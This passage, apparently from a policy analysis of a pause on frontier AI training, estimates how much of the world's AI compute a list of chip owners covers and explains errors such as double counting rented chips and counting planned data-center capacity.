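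The labs' share is also growing. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* shows that Anthropic spent more than 20 times as much on compute in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2023. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute and their share grows by a third each year, reaching 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. Their growth would have to slow as they ran out of other companies' chips to rent, but a target based on their 2025 share would soon be too low.

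Still, the critic is right that the share of all compute is not enough by itself. The 3.6 million H100e left after a 90 percent cut is more than the roughly 2.9 million that OpenAI and Anthropic together used at the end of 2025. A company that could rent all of it could keep training frontier models. Even the 360,000 H100e left after a 99 percent cut is close to the 400,000 that OpenAI had at the end of 2024. Cutting the share of all compute reduces the total amount of AI work the world can do, but a pause also needs to limit how much of the remaining compute any one user can combine, because that determines whether anyone can still do a very large training run.

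### Checks on a finished list

The easiest mistake to make is counting a chip under both its owner and its user, which can make a list appear to reach 90 percent when it doesn't. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rented nearly all of their compute, mostly from the hyperscalers. Adding their 11 and 7 percent to the hyperscalers' 71 percent gives 89 percent, but most of those added chips were already counted, so including the two labs contributes very little. Double counting can also make a share look too small if it inflates the world total, as happened when Epoch AI left Oracle's chips in its "Other" category.

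Counting planned capacity is another common source of error. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports on an International Energy Agency study that counted 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. At 1,000 H100e per megawatt, that would be 50 million H100e, more than the entire operating stock. By contrast, Epoch AI's 99 sites had 15.7 GW of IT power running in early December. Some plans are also delayed. Microsoft, for example, paused construction of the second phase at Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025.

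Dividing a list's total compute by its claimed share of the world total can expose this kind of mistake. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that more than 60 sites, operating or under construction in July, had about 12 million H100e and 27 percent of the world's deployed compute. Those figures imply a world stock of 44 million H100e, which is well above the estimate for December and even further above the roughly 27 million that were probably operating in July. Either the 12 million included unfinished buildings or the 27 percent was out of date.

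Chips that a company has bought but not installed belong in a separate column of the list. At the end of 2025, Google held 25 percent of all chips sold, but shutting it down would have cut operating compute by only 21 percent.

A list of firms is less sensitive than a list of measured sites to errors in estimated total sales, but more sensitive to errors about who bought the chips. Suppose Nvidia had sold 10 percent more compute than Epoch AI estimates. The hyperscalers would own about 60 percent of the extra chips, so their compute would rise along with the world total, and their share would fall only from 71 to 70 percent. The measured sites' share would fall from 46 to about 43 percent, because the compute found at those sites would stay the same while the world total rose.

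Every list should give a range for the share of world AI compute it covers, and governments should plan around the low end. The seven largest owners and all official Chinese buyers hold an estimated 84 percent. That share falls to about 77 percent if Epoch AI has misread what Nvidia said about its largest customers, and rises to about 88 percent if Chinese firms own as much compute as customs records suggest is in China. At the low end, switching off all of these owners' chips would leave 8.3 million H100e running, more than twice what a 90 percent cut would allow.
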